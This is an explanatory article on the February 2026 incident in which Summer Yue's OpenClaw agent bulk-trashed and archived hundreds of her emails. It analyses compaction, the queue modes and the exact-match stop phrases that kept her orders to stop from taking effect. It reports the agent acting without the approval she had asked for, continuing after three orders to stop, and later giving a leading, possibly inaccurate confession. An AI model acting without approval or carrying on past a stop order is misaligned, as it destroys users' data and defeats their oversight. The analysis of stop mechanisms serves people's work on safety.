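# Why OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop

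## How a locally run agent takes orders from a phone

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets a language model run commands, read and write files, browse the web, and handle email on a person's own computer. The user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Such programs are called agents because the model works through a task without a person directing each step. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, sent messages from her phone telling her OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her email. It kept deleting email until she reached the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, where it was running.

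Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started the project in November 2025. In the post that introduced the name OpenClaw, Steinberger describes it as a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". It then became Clawd or Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers objected. For a few days it was Moltbot, and since the end of January 2026 it has been OpenClaw. (Older copies of its manual still carry the earlier names.)

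OpenClaw spread very fast. It had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, in early February (Fortune, 2026) and 196,000 by 15 February, less than three months after the first commit (Willison, 2026). TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) put the previous month's downloads at an estimated 2.3 million. Neither stars nor downloads measure the number of users, since a star is a kind of bookmark and one person can download a program many times. The security company Censys looked for running copies and found 21,639 that answered from the open internet on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week before (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). A copy set up the way the manual recommends does not answer from the open internet, so the real number of installations was higher, probably by a lot.

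### The route of one message

Suppose a user who is away from home sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to move newsletters more than a month old from their inbox to the trash.

The phone sends the instruction to WhatsApp's servers, not directly to the computer at home. On that computer, a part of OpenClaw called the gateway runs all the time, keeps its own connection to WhatsApp, and receives the message through it. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* (January 2026 edition) describes a single long-running gateway per computer, which holds the connections to all the chat services. Telegram, Signal, Slack or iMessage could take WhatsApp's place. The gateway also has a control page that opens in a browser, but by default only the computer it runs on can reach that page. Away from home, a user who has not set up remote access beforehand can therefore reach the agent only through chat.

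The gateway then finds the session, or stored conversation, that the message belongs to and starts a run, which lasts from the incoming message to the agent's final reply. It combines OpenClaw's standing instructions, some files the user keeps for the agent, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, although OpenClaw also works with models that run on the user's own hardware.

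The model can only send text back, so it cannot act on the computer or the mailbox directly. When the task calls for an action, the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request that the program on the home computer carries out. On 1 February Willison (2026) asked a running copy to list its tools, which included ones for reading, writing and editing files and for controlling a browser. The list also included `exec`, which runs a shell command (a line of text like those typed into a terminal window), and `process`, which lists the commands that are still running and can kill them. With `exec` the agent can operate any program on the machine that accepts typed commands, including a mail program that already has access to the user's account. These commands run directly on the home computer unless the user sets up a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*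 (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) treats the fact that a sentence in plain language can lead to a system-level action on the user's machine as one of the traits that separate OpenClaw from an ordinary chatbot.

In the example, the shell command contacts Google's servers, presents the stored credential and sends a request to move some messages to the trash, which Gmail carries out. The command prints a line or two about the outcome, and the program passes that text to the model. When the task is finished, the model writes a reply that travels back through the gateway and WhatsApp to the phone. This is an ordinary way to use OpenClaw. Its FAQ suggests connecting Gmail as a good first project, and the top five everyday uses it lists include sending a task from a phone and getting the result back in the chat.

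A "locally run" agent still uses a model, a chat service and a mailbox that are somewhere else. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, the sessions, memory files and settings stay on the computer that runs the gateway, while the model provider receives whatever the agent sends it and the chat service stores the messages that pass through it. The credentials are also on the gateway computer. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester whom Krebs on Security (2026) quotes, found that a badly configured control page let strangers read the agent's whole configuration file, including every key and token in it.

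This affects how a user can stop the agent. The model's provider has no credentials for the mailbox, Google receives valid requests from a program the user has authorised, and WhatsApp only carries messages. The agent connects to all three services from the home computer, which the user doesn't have at hand when sending orders from a phone.

### The agent loop

A task like clearing out an inbox takes many actions, and the model cannot plan them all in advance, because it has to see what the inbox contains. So the program calls the model again and again. The manual's term for this is the agent loop, and one turn of it goes as follows:

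1. The program sends the model the conversation so far, including the results of earlier actions.
2. The model generates a reply, which may contain one tool call or several.
3. The program carries out those tool calls.
4. It adds the results to the conversation and returns to step 1. If the reply contained no tool call, the run is over.

OpenClaw's agent loop has no fixed number of turns. OpenClaw builds on pi, a library by Mario Zechner, whose documentation, *Agent core*, describes a loop that executes tool calls until the model stops requesting them. The loop also has a time limit, but the default is 48 hours in the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Agent loop*.

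If the user sends a second message during a run, the gateway receives it almost at once, because it does not pause for the run. But the message reaches the model only as part of the text the model gets in step 1. If it arrives during step 2, the model is already generating a reply to an older text. If it arrives during step 3, a command is running and the model is idle. In both cases the message has to wait. It cannot start a second run alongside the first, because OpenClaw allows only one run at a time in each session.

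The model can read a new message at only two points, either just before the next model call in the same run or after that run ends, when the message starts a new run. A setting called the queue mode determines which. If a message telling the agent to stop deleting emails has to wait for the run to end, the agent may have nothing left to delete by the time the model reads it.

Even the earlier moment can come well after the user sends a message. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, also from May 2026, says that the program finishes every tool call in the model's current reply, then collects the waiting messages and adds them to the conversation for the next model call. So if one reply contains three commands, each of which clears out a different sender's newsletters, and the user writes "wait" during the first, all three will finish before the model receives the message. Under the rule in a January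 2026 edition of OpenClaw's manual, a message sent during an active run cancelled the tool calls that had not yet begun. Neither version interrupts a tool call that is already running, so neither helps if the model has written a single shell command that goes through a thousand emails one by one, because the whole command counts as one tool call.

The loop can also cause the agent to lose instructions the user gave much earlier. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and because the program resends the conversation at every call, a long run eventually fills that space. OpenClaw then performs compaction: it has a model summarise the older part of the conversation, replaces that part with the summary, and keeps the recent messages word for word. According to OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), in the edition current in mid-February, compaction is on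 by default, and a notice of it appears only in a detailed display mode or when the user asks for the agent's status. Suppose the user began with "Look through my inbox and suggest what to delete, but don't delete anything until I say yes." Four hundred emails later, the summary might read: "User wants the inbox cleaned up. 400 messages reviewed, 260 old newsletters identified for deletion." The summary omits the requirement to wait for approval, so the next model call goes out without it. The full history remains on disk, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, but the model receives only the summary of the older messages. (For lasting rules, the manual recommends having the agent write them into one of its permanent files rather than relying on the chat.) Compaction can therefore explain why an agent starts deleting without permission. It is a poor explanation for why the agent would carry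 on after a fresh "stop", because compaction leaves recent messages unchanged.

### Three meanings of "stop"

When a user types "stop" into the chat, the program may pass it to the model as an ordinary message. In that case, the message has to wait for one of the gaps described above. For the agent to stop, the provider's servers then have to answer, and the model has to request no further actions. The model could also use the `process` tool to kill a command it started earlier, but nothing in the program forces it to do either. The model receives "stop" as one line at the end of a long text, most of which is still about cleaning up the inbox.

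The same word may instead work as a command to the gateway, which checks incoming text against a list of known phrases and, on a match, ends the run itself without involving the model. OpenClaw's manual lists `/stop` as one such command and a cancel signal as one way a run can end early. This works without waiting for a gap in the loop or relying on the model to stop. But the user has to get the wording right, and the phone offers little help, because a message the gateway will act on looks exactly like one it will only pass along. Ending the run also doesn't settle what happens to a shell command already in progress.

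The user can also stop the program through the operating system, which runs every program as a process and can kill that process whatever it is doing. This requires access to the computer, either at the keyboard or through a remote login set up in advance. It works without the chat service or the model, and the gateway does not have to recognise a command. Yue, who wrote that she "had to RUN" to her Mac mini, used the keyboard.

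Killing a process may not stop the other processes it started, and the gateway itself may restart. The operating notes in OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* include supervision by launchd on macOS or systemd on Linux, which start background programs and can restart them when they exit. On a Mac set up this way, a user who kills the gateway's process without also switching off the background service may find a new gateway running shortly afterwards.

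## What Yue reported and what the screenshots show

Yue is the source of nearly everything on record about the case. She described it on X in late February 2026, posted screenshots of her chat with the agent, and answered some of the people who questioned her. Reporters worked from that material and had no second witness or technical records. A detail repeated in many articles may therefore come from a single sentence of hers, or have no source at all.

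The articles date her posts to Sunday, the weekend or Monday 23 February, and all are right. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID. The ID in the link Willison gave in *Quoting Summer Yue* (2026) corresponds to 07:34 UTC on Monday 23 February, which was 11:34 PM on Sunday in California. The deletions are harder to date. The chat messages are timestamped 6:00 to 6:03 PM, and one of the agent's commands used a cut-off of 15 February, exactly a week before that Sunday. That would fit an exchange earlier the same evening, but Yue did not give the day in the posts that the press quoted.

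### The instruction and the toy inbox

In the post that spread most widely, Yue wrote that she told her agent "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". (A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible.) In a follow-up post, which Willison also copied, she wrote that she had asked the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and had added "don't action until I tell you to". "Confirm before acting" was probably her shorthand for this longer order.

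The same routine had worked for weeks on her "toy inbox", which was small and held nothing important. Yue wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", the step in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. She said the agent lost her original instruction during that step. On X, the software developer Michael Kove asked her whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied, in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She added that "real inboxes hit different" and that the weeks on the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

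If her explanation is right, those weeks of testing may have shown only that the agent obeyed an instruction it could still read, not what it would do once the instruction had dropped out. A small inbox may never fill the model's context window, and until the window fills, the instruction stays in the conversation word for word.

Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, and nobody has published evidence that would confirm it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* states as fact that the summary omitted her rule, but the text of the summary is not public. Yue also did not explain how she knew that compaction had happened. The agent's commands were appearing in her chat, which suggests that she had turned on the detailed display mode and may have seen a notice of compaction. A notice would have shown that compaction had happened, but not what the summary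 left out.

Losing the rule also doesn't quite explain why the agent started deleting mail, since without an instruction to wait it could just as well have delivered its list of suggestions. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old email in some of Yue's other accounts when she gave it this one, which may explain the deletions. The "too" in her instruction is consistent with that report. A summary that dropped her restriction might still have described a clean-up in which the agent was free to act, and the model could have assumed the same was true of the new inbox. This is a guess, since it also depends on the missing summary.

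Another user on X suspected that the agent had standing instructions to take initiative. Yue replied that before the incident she had removed every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's "md files", the text files that hold its lasting instructions. "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes this reply, but most of the coverage leaves out that Yue did not consider the case fully explained.

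### Four messages in three minutes

The main screenshot, which Willison describes, covers about three minutes. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". Meanwhile, the agent was filling the chat with shell commands, each labelled "Exec". One searched the inbox for up to twenty messages at a time. Another came with the line "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and excluded only mail already on the agent's "keep list".

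At 6:01 Yue wrote "Do not do that", and at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything". Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that the agent next wrote "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it" and a note to keep repeating the step until no old mail was left. At 6:03 Yue wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The lines in the screenshot that look like the agent's replies to Yue are comments in its shell commands. They begin with a # sign, which marks a note that the computer skips when it runs the command. The model wrote these notes to label what each command was for, and OpenClaw displayed the commands in the chat, where they appeared between Yue's messages. Several writers have read the exchange as an argument. Landymore describes the agent as "blowing her off", and The Canary claims that it took her orders to stop as prompts to go "nuclear". The Canary also has the order of events wrong,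 because the "nuclear option" line came before Yue's first objection.

None of the notes refers to anything Yue had written, and they would make just as much sense if her messages had never arrived. Her messages may have been waiting in the gateway while the model went on without them, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A screenshot of the chat doesn't show which happened, because it shows when Yue sent a message but not when, or whether, the program passed it to the model.

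News reports differ on how many times Yue told the agent to stop. Tom's Hardware counts two orders, but the screenshot shows four messages from her, a question followed by three orders to stop. Only two of those orders contain the word "stop", which may explain the count of two. Tom's Hardware also cites readers who said that the single word "stop" is a built-in OpenClaw command. Yue did not send that word on its own in any of the four messages.

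Sources also disagree about which messaging app Yue used. Landymore names WhatsApp, while Channel15's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) says she used a private Telegram account "like most OpenClaw users", which sounds more like an assumption than a report. Krebs on Security mentions only instant messages. WhatsApp is better supported, because Willison describes the screenshot itself as a conversation in "WhatsApp or similar". With either app, her messages would have gone to the same gateway on the Mac mini.

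The screenshot does not cover what happened after 6:03. Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning the Mac mini. These two statements are the only evidence that the deletions went on until she reached the computer. They are credible, because she was watching the commands come in and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing story about herself. But she didn't say when she killed the processes, so there is no way to tell whether the agent ran for one more minute or ten, or how much of the mail it moved after her first order to stop.

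### How much mail the agent removed

The best available count of affected emails comes from the agent, which wrote in the later exchange that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" from the inbox. Yue also posted that exchange and did not correct the agent's statement. Archived messages leave the inbox but stay in the account, while Gmail keeps trashed messages for a while before erasing them. Nobody has published how many of the emails were trashed and how many were archived, or how many Yue later restored.

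Several reports are more exact or more dramatic than this. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at over 200, which is compatible with "hundreds", but Yue does not give that number in any of her quoted posts. IBTimes UK says thousands of messages vanished as she watched, but none of her quoted statements supports "thousands". It describes the mail as professional correspondence, while Tom's Hardware calls it personal. Yue wrote only of her "real inbox" and covered up the account details in the screenshots.

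The most common exaggeration is that the agent deleted everything. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. The headline of 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* gives the same impression, although the article's first sentence describes her scrambling to stop the deletion. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* refers to the entire inbox in its headline but to hundreds of emails in its text. In early March, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, said on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair in Barcelona, that the agent had "deleted her entire inbox". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), which reports the remark, says Yue's post had close to 10 million views by then.

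There is no proof that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, and it probably did not. Her phrase about watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" describes a deletion in progress, which she interrupted. Even if the commands in the screenshot had finished, they would not have emptied the inbox. The "nuclear option" excluded mail that had arrived since 15 February and anything on the keep list, and the notes that followed it were also about "old" mail.

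By contrast, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) understates what happened by recording that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue and the agent both said it had already moved many of them. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) comes closer with "hundreds", but its summary, labeled "AI generated", counts all of them as deleted and omits the archiving.

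### The agent's apology

After killing the processes, Yue went back to the chat and asked the agent about what it had done. The Daily Star gives the fullest text of the exchange. Yue wrote that she had asked the agent not to act on anything until she approved, and added, "do you remember that?" In the same message, she said it seemed to have been deleting her emails without approval, and that only killing the processes had stopped it.

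The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It said she was right to be upset and admitted that the bulk trashing and archiving had directly broken her rule. It promised, "It won't happen again," and said it had saved a new rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before carrying anything out.

The agent's apology is poor evidence that it knowingly disobeyed Yue, though some of the coverage treats it as a confession. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged remembering the order and violating it anyway, and The Canary writes that it "simply opted" to violate the order. An agent that understood its instruction and overrode it would be much more alarming than one that had lost the instruction.

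A language model has no memory of its earlier work beyond the text it receives with each call. The model wrote the apology in a later call than the deletions, from different text. Yue had just repeated the rule in her question, so the model could have written "Yes, I remember" even if the rule had been absent during the deletions.

Her question was also leading. In it, she stated the rule, accused the agent of breaking it, and said she had been forced to kill the processes. Agreeing and apologizing is the obvious way to continue such a text, whatever the true cause was. The answer would be more credible as a report of the agent's earlier state if it included something Yue had not just told the agent.

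Yue had mentioned only deletion, but the agent's reply added that it had also archived mail, that the total ran to hundreds, and that it had shown her no plan. These details may have had a real basis, since results from the earlier commands may still have been in the conversation or in files the agent could open. Yue could also check them against her mailbox. They deserve more trust than "I violated it", because no checkable evidence supports that statement as a claim about what the agent knew at the time.

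The agent's apology also conflicts with Yue's own explanation. Compaction can be the cause only if it removed her instruction, and in that case the agent did not knowingly break it. The agent may have lost the rule, deleted the mail, and later found the rule again in the stored conversation. "I remember" would then be true when it wrote the apology but not while it was deleting the mail. The exchange doesn't show which account is correct.

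Even if the agent's apology was truthful, it addressed only part of the incident. The agent admitted to acting without approval, but the parts of its reply that the press quoted don't explain why three orders to stop had no effect, although Yue had asked about this.

### Records that would settle the case

Yue published screenshots but not the session log, which is the most useful missing item. Compaction does not erase the log, so the Mac mini probably held a record of the whole episode. The log would show whether the instruction survived in the compaction summary. It should also show where Yue's messages entered the conversation and what the agent did after each one.

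Yue's quoted posts and the news reports don't include the version of OpenClaw she was running. The version matters because, between January and May 2026, the project changed how it handles messages that arrive during a run, and her case falls within that period. The posts and reports also omit the model and her settings, including the queue mode, which determines how long an ordinary message has to wait.

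There appears to be no official post-mortem from OpenClaw's developers or Meta. The closest thing to a formal record is an entry in the AI Incident Database, which the database's editors created on 18 June from a single Business Insider article. They date the incident to 23 February, the date of Yue's posts.

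## Which words OpenClaw treated as an order to stop

Yue's session log is private, but OpenClaw's public source code shows which messages the gateway would have recognised as orders to stop. At the time of the incident, its list had six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of the four messages in Yue's screenshot matched an entry, though the single word "stop" would have.

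### The six-word list

OpenClaw's commit *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* replaced the old rule and still shows it, because a commit records a change to a program's source code, including the lines removed. Under the old rule, a short function trimmed spaces from both ends of an incoming message, converted it to lower case, and checked whether the result exactly matched one of the six words. If it didn't, OpenClaw treated the message as ordinary text for the model.

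OpenClaw treated a message as an order to stop only if the whole message matched a listed word. The function converted messages to lowercase before comparing them, so "STOP" and "Stop" both worked. Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" became "stop openclaw", which contains a listed word but doesn't match one. The function also trimmed surrounding spaces but left punctuation in place, so OpenClaw treated "Stop!" as ordinary text.

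The command `/stop` had a separate, equally strict check. @gguf/claw's *Slash Commands* (a repackaged copy of OpenClaw's manual, numbered 2026.2.20) lists four commands that also work inside a sentence, as in "hey /status". `/stop` is not one of them, so "please /stop" would have gone to the model. `/abort` did not work either, although "abort" without the slash did. The gateway silently ignored commands from unauthorised senders.

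The readers cited by Tom's Hardware were therefore right that "stop" was a built-in command. OpenClaw's FAQ already listed the six words, with the instruction to send them as standalone messages. But a user could easily miss them. The manual's long list of commands includes `/stop` without explanation and omits the plain words, and another passage about controlling a run mentioned only `/stop`.

By default, OpenClaw registers its commands with Telegram and Discord, which can then suggest them when the user types a slash. The manual lists WhatsApp as a service without this feature. If Yue was using WhatsApp, as seems likely, the app would not have shown her that `/stop` existed.

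### Two corrections within days

The commit expanded the list from six entries to twenty. Many of the new entries add words that a user might put after "stop", such as "agent", "run" or "current action". Others include "please stop", "stop please", "stop openclaw" and several ways of writing "stop don't do anything", including one without the apostrophe.

The commit also loosened the comparison. The gateway now removed punctuation from the end of a message, reduced repeated spaces to one, and converted curly apostrophes, which many phones insert automatically, into straight ones. "Stop!" would work, and so would "stop openclaw!!!", one of the examples in the commit's tests.

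These tests are short checks that the code does what its developers intend, and some of them contain messages that the gateway must not treat as an order to stop. An older test required it to reject "stop please", which suggests that someone had considered polite orders and deliberately excluded them. The commit reversed that decision and added "do not do that" to the rejected phrases.

OpenClaw reversed that rejection in its next release, 2026.2.24. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list "do not do that" among the accepted phrases, along with stop words in nine languages besides English. The release was out by 25 February, when the Openclaw Newsletter listed it in the same issue as the news about Yue's inbox.

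The table shows the results of applying the old rule and its two replacements to Yue's messages, as Willison transcribed them from the screenshot, and to the word "stop" on its own.

| Message | Six-word list | First commit | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No match | No match | No match |
| "Do not do that" | No match | No match | Match |
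| "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Match | Match |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Match | Match |
| "stop" (not sent by Yue) | Match | Match | Match |

No sensible rule would treat the question in the first row as an order to stop, so the release would have recognized every message it should have.

The developers were probably working from her screenshot, because all three of her orders turned up in the project within days of her posts. "Stop don't do anything" went into the list word for word, and they were unlikely to think of that phrase independently. The commit's change log entry gives "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of an emergency message. "Do not do that" appears in the same commit as a phrase to reject, and then in the release as one to accept.

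Still, neither the commit nor the release notes mention Yue or any incident. The notes refer to pull request 25103 (a proposed change that other developers can review before it joins the main code) and include thanks to two GitHub accounts, Steinberger's `steipete` and `vincentkoc`. No public statement by Steinberger linking the change to her case has surfaced, so the evidence for a connection is the change's wording and timing.

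### How far this applies to Yue's Mac mini

Yue's version of OpenClaw very likely did not recognise her orders to stop, though the code is not proof without her version number. Release 2026.2.24 came out after her posts, so she could not have been using it. An older official version could have recognised her orders only if the project had once accepted those phrases, removed them, and then added them again in February, and nothing in the commit suggests that it did.

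She may still have been running a modified copy of OpenClaw, or a bug may have kept her messages from reaching the gateway. In group chats, OpenClaw adds labels such as the sender's name to a message before giving it to the model. An existing test confirms that the gateway can still find `/stop` in the original text, which rules out the labels as a problem, at least for slash commands.

It is less certain that a bare "stop" would have saved her email. The gateway would very probably have recognised the word, but even a recognised order can fail. In June, the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) reported a fix for a bug that made `/stop` useless while `/compact`, the command for requesting compaction, was running. The program had not registered that work as an active run, so `/stop` had nothing to cancel. This bug probably played no part in Yue's case, because her agent was issuing shell commands when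 she wrote to it.

### Should the match be exact?

Release 2026.2.24 lengthened the list but kept the rule described in its notes as "strict standalone matching". A message still has to consist only of a listed phrase, apart from small differences in spelling and punctuation. There are good reasons for this rule, but Yue's experience casts doubt on it.

If the gateway looked for the six old words anywhere in a message, "Find the bus stop nearest my hotel" would end the run. So would "Don't stop until every invoice is filed", which asks for the opposite. "Wait" would cause even more accidental stops, because people use it all the time when giving instructions ("wait for my reply before you book"). Someone who talks to an agent all day would keep ending runs by accident, sometimes halfway through a job, with only half the files in a folder moved.

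Exact matching also avoids relying on a language model to decide whether a message is an order to stop. Comparing two pieces of text takes almost no time and gives the same result every time. A model could recognize "no no no, leave my inbox alone" as an order to stop, but it takes longer, sometimes misreads a message, and may be unavailable if the provider has an outage. If the agent's own model makes the decision, the user is also relying on the thing they are trying to stop.

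Users of other agents have asked for this kind of reliability. Good First Issue, a site that collects open problems from software projects, reproduces a user's complaint about Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal. The Escape key and Ctrl+C had both taken on other functions, and the user wrote that neither could be trusted to interrupt the agent. The user asked for a single control that always ends the agent's loop and does nothing else. OpenClaw's `/stop` comes close to that, but users have to remember the command, whereas they could find a key by looking at the keyboard.

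Yue evidently had forgotten it or never learned it, even after weeks of using her agent. Her last message, in capitals and with the program's name, was about as clear as an order to stop can be. But people who feel ignored tend to add words, and under the old rule OpenClaw did not treat a message with extra words as an order to stop.

The failure was also hard to notice. According to the manual, the reply to `/stop` includes the number of helper runs it ended. A message that doesn't match gets no such reply, so the user sees only that the agent is carrying on, and can't tell whether the wording was wrong or the agent is slow to react. A panicking user has little reason to guess that a shorter message would work better.

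A longer list helps only with phrases that someone has thought to add. The current edition of OpenClaw's manual, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists twenty English phrases, but not "stop it", "stop now", "cancel" or "stop deleting my email". A later copy of OpenClaw's test file requires the gateway to accept "do not do that" and "please stop" but reject "please do not do that". The file has five entries for Russian alone, because speakers may use different verbs or different forms of the same verb.

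The first commit removed punctuation only from the end of a message, so OpenClaw would have treated Yue's "Stop don't do anything" as an order to stop, but not the same words with a comma, "Stop, don't do anything".

The current manual also omits "wait" from the old list and adds "halt", without explaining either change. "Wait" is the most likely of the six to be sent on its own in ordinary conversation, by a user who wants a moment to type a correction but doesn't want to end the run, so the developers may have found that it caused too many false stops. "Halt" may have been added as a German word, since it comes first in a group of German words in the test file. That file still accepts "wait", so the removal probably came later. If the code now matches the manual, OpenClaw will treat "wait" as an ordinary message, even when a user who learned the old list sends it in an emergency.

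GoClaw, another agent program, makes stopping easier without searching every sentence for "stop" by letting users choose their own emergency phrases. Its *Panic Stop* page lists "STOP" as the only default and suggests adding words such as "CANCEL" and "HALT". People are more likely to remember a phrase they picked themselves. But they have to pick it before anything goes wrong, and the users who do so are probably the ones who would have read the manual anyway.

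OpenClaw could also apply a looser rule only while a run is active, for example by treating any message of up to five words that begins with "stop" as an order to stop. That rule would have matched two of Yue's three orders without any special entries. It would also match "stop by the florist's website", so it might be better for the gateway to pause the run and ask what the user meant. After a mistake, the user would then only have to send one extra reply.

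An easier option would be to leave the matching as it is and have the gateway reply at once to any ordinary message that arrives during a run. The reply would be a fixed line saying that the agent is still working and that `/stop` will end the run. Frequent users would find this annoying, and it would need a setting to turn it off. But Yue's question at 6:00 PM would have triggered the reply, and she would have seen the right command before she first told the agent to stop.

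## What happened to messages that were not recognised

If a run is active, a message that doesn't match an abort phrase has to wait, and how long depends on the queue mode. Under the default mode in February 2026, it waited until the agent had finished its task. Yue's three orders to stop were therefore probably held in the gateway while the model went on deleting her email.

### The queue modes

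The mid-2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists four modes:

- `followup`: The gateway holds each message until the run ends, then starts a new run for it. Three waiting messages lead to three further runs.
- `collect`: The gateway also waits for the run to end, but it combines the waiting messages and starts one new run for all of them.
- `steer`: The gateway adds the message to the run in progress, and the model receives it with its next call.
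- `interrupt`: The gateway ends the run at once and starts a new one with the newest message.

(Earlier editions also had `steer-backlog`, which delivered a message during the run and then again afterwards.)

Holding messages back is a sensible way to handle most of what people send to an agent. People split one thought over several messages or remember a detail a minute later ("also check the spam folder"), and they would get overlapping replies if every message started its own run. The January manual says the queue is there to prevent collisions between runs and to limit the cost of model calls. In `collect` mode, the gateway also waits for a second of quiet before it starts the new run, in case the user is still typing. Holding a message back does little harm if the message adds to the task, but a lot if it is meant to end the task.

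`interrupt` is the only one of the four modes in which any message ends the run. Yue's question at 6:00 PM would have ended it, but so would "thanks" or a thumbs-up, which may be why the January manual labels the mode "legacy". The new run also starts in the same conversation, which still contains the unfinished clean-up, so a model that receives "What's going on?" could answer the question and then go back to deleting.

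A user can change the mode from the phone by sending `/queue interrupt` or `/queue steer` as a standalone message, and the setting lasts for that session. But a user who remembers this command in an emergency would probably also remember `/stop`, which is shorter.

### The default in February

The 3 January edition of OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026) lists `collect` as the default for every chat service. The 16 January edition lists the same default in OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy kept by a project that branched off from OpenClaw.

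The evidence for February is less direct. A copy of OpenClaw's *Configuration* numbered 2026.2.4, and so probably from the first week of the month, contains a sample queue setting. The sample uses `collect` both as the general setting and for WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, iMessage and the browser chat, but the page doesn't list this as the default. It also sets a pause of one second and a limit of twenty waiting messages. The January editions list those values as defaults, so the sample probably just repeats the defaults.

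The project switched the default to `steer` in release 2026.4.29. The *OpenClaw Changelog Guide* (changelogs.info, 2026) reproduces the release notes under the date 29 April, about nine weeks after Yue's posts. The notes don't mention her case. `collect` was the default on the day her agent deleted her email, unless the project changed the default twice in between without recording it.

At least one user had already run into the problem. An anonymous note that was online by March, *Streaming Responsiveness & Queue Mode*, describes `collect` as the default. Its author complained that there was "No way to say 'stop, do this instead'" during a run, and switched to `steer`. The note is weak evidence of how well that worked, because its list of observations is still blank. It does mention a disadvantage of `steer`: an automatic notification arriving in the same session can make the agent abandon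 a long task halfway.

Updating OpenClaw doesn't necessarily move a user to the new default. According to the mid-2026 manual, the gateway first checks for a mode set for the session, then for one set for the chat service, then for a general setting, and uses the default only if it finds none of these. Someone who copied February's sample into their settings file would therefore still have `collect` on WhatsApp, unless they have since edited it.

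Yue's queue mode is unknown. She had edited her agent's instruction files, so she was comfortable changing its setup, but those files do not contain the queue mode.

### A worked timeline

The following example uses invented durations. An agent is moving old newsletters to the trash, twenty at a time. The model takes five seconds to write each command, and the command takes five seconds to run. After sixty commands, the model takes another five seconds to write a closing reply. If nobody interrupts it, the run lasts 10 minutes and 5 seconds and moves 1,200 emails to the trash.

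The user writes "Do not do that" 1 minute and 37 seconds into the run. By then nine commands have finished and the tenth is halfway through.

| Queue mode | When the model receives the message | Emails in the trash by then |
|---|---|---|
| `interrupt` | 1:37, at the start of a new run | 180 to 200 |
| `steer` | 1:40, when the tenth command has finished | 200 |
| `followup` | 10:05, after the closing reply | 1,200 |
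| `collect` | 10:05, after the closing reply | 1,200 |

The range for `interrupt` depends on what happens to the tenth command when the gateway ends the run. Under `steer`, the model still has to act on the message. If it does, it answers at 1:45 without requesting another command, and the run ends.

Under `followup` and `collect`, the model receives the order to stop only after the run that deletes the emails has ended, so neither mode prevents any of the deletions. The model can then apologise or offer to move the emails back out of the trash. If the user has sent two more messages in the meantime, `collect` delivers all three together, while `followup` delivers the first alone and starts further runs for the others.

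`steer` does so well in this example only because the commands are short. Suppose the model had instead written one command that loops through all sixty batches. It would start five seconds into the run and finish at 5:05. Since `steer` does not interrupt a running command, the message sent at 1:37 would reach the model at 5:05, with all 1,200 emails in the trash. Under `collect` it would arrive at 5:10, after the closing reply. The better mode would have gained the user five seconds. (This assumes that the program waits for the command to finish. OpenClaw can also run commands in the background.)

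When a reply contained several commands, the January version of `steer` cancelled any that had not begun, while the May version carried them all out first. According to the current edition of OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the program can again skip commands that have not started, unless the model issued them to run in parallel.

The current edition also describes a "Send now" link that interrupts some kinds of running tools so that a waiting message gets through sooner. The link is on the browser control page, so a user with only a chat app will not see it.

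### Three readings of "the agent ignored her"

People who say the agent ignored Yue could mean that her messages never reached the model during the run, that they reached it late, or that the model read them and kept deleting. Only the third is ignoring someone in the usual sense.

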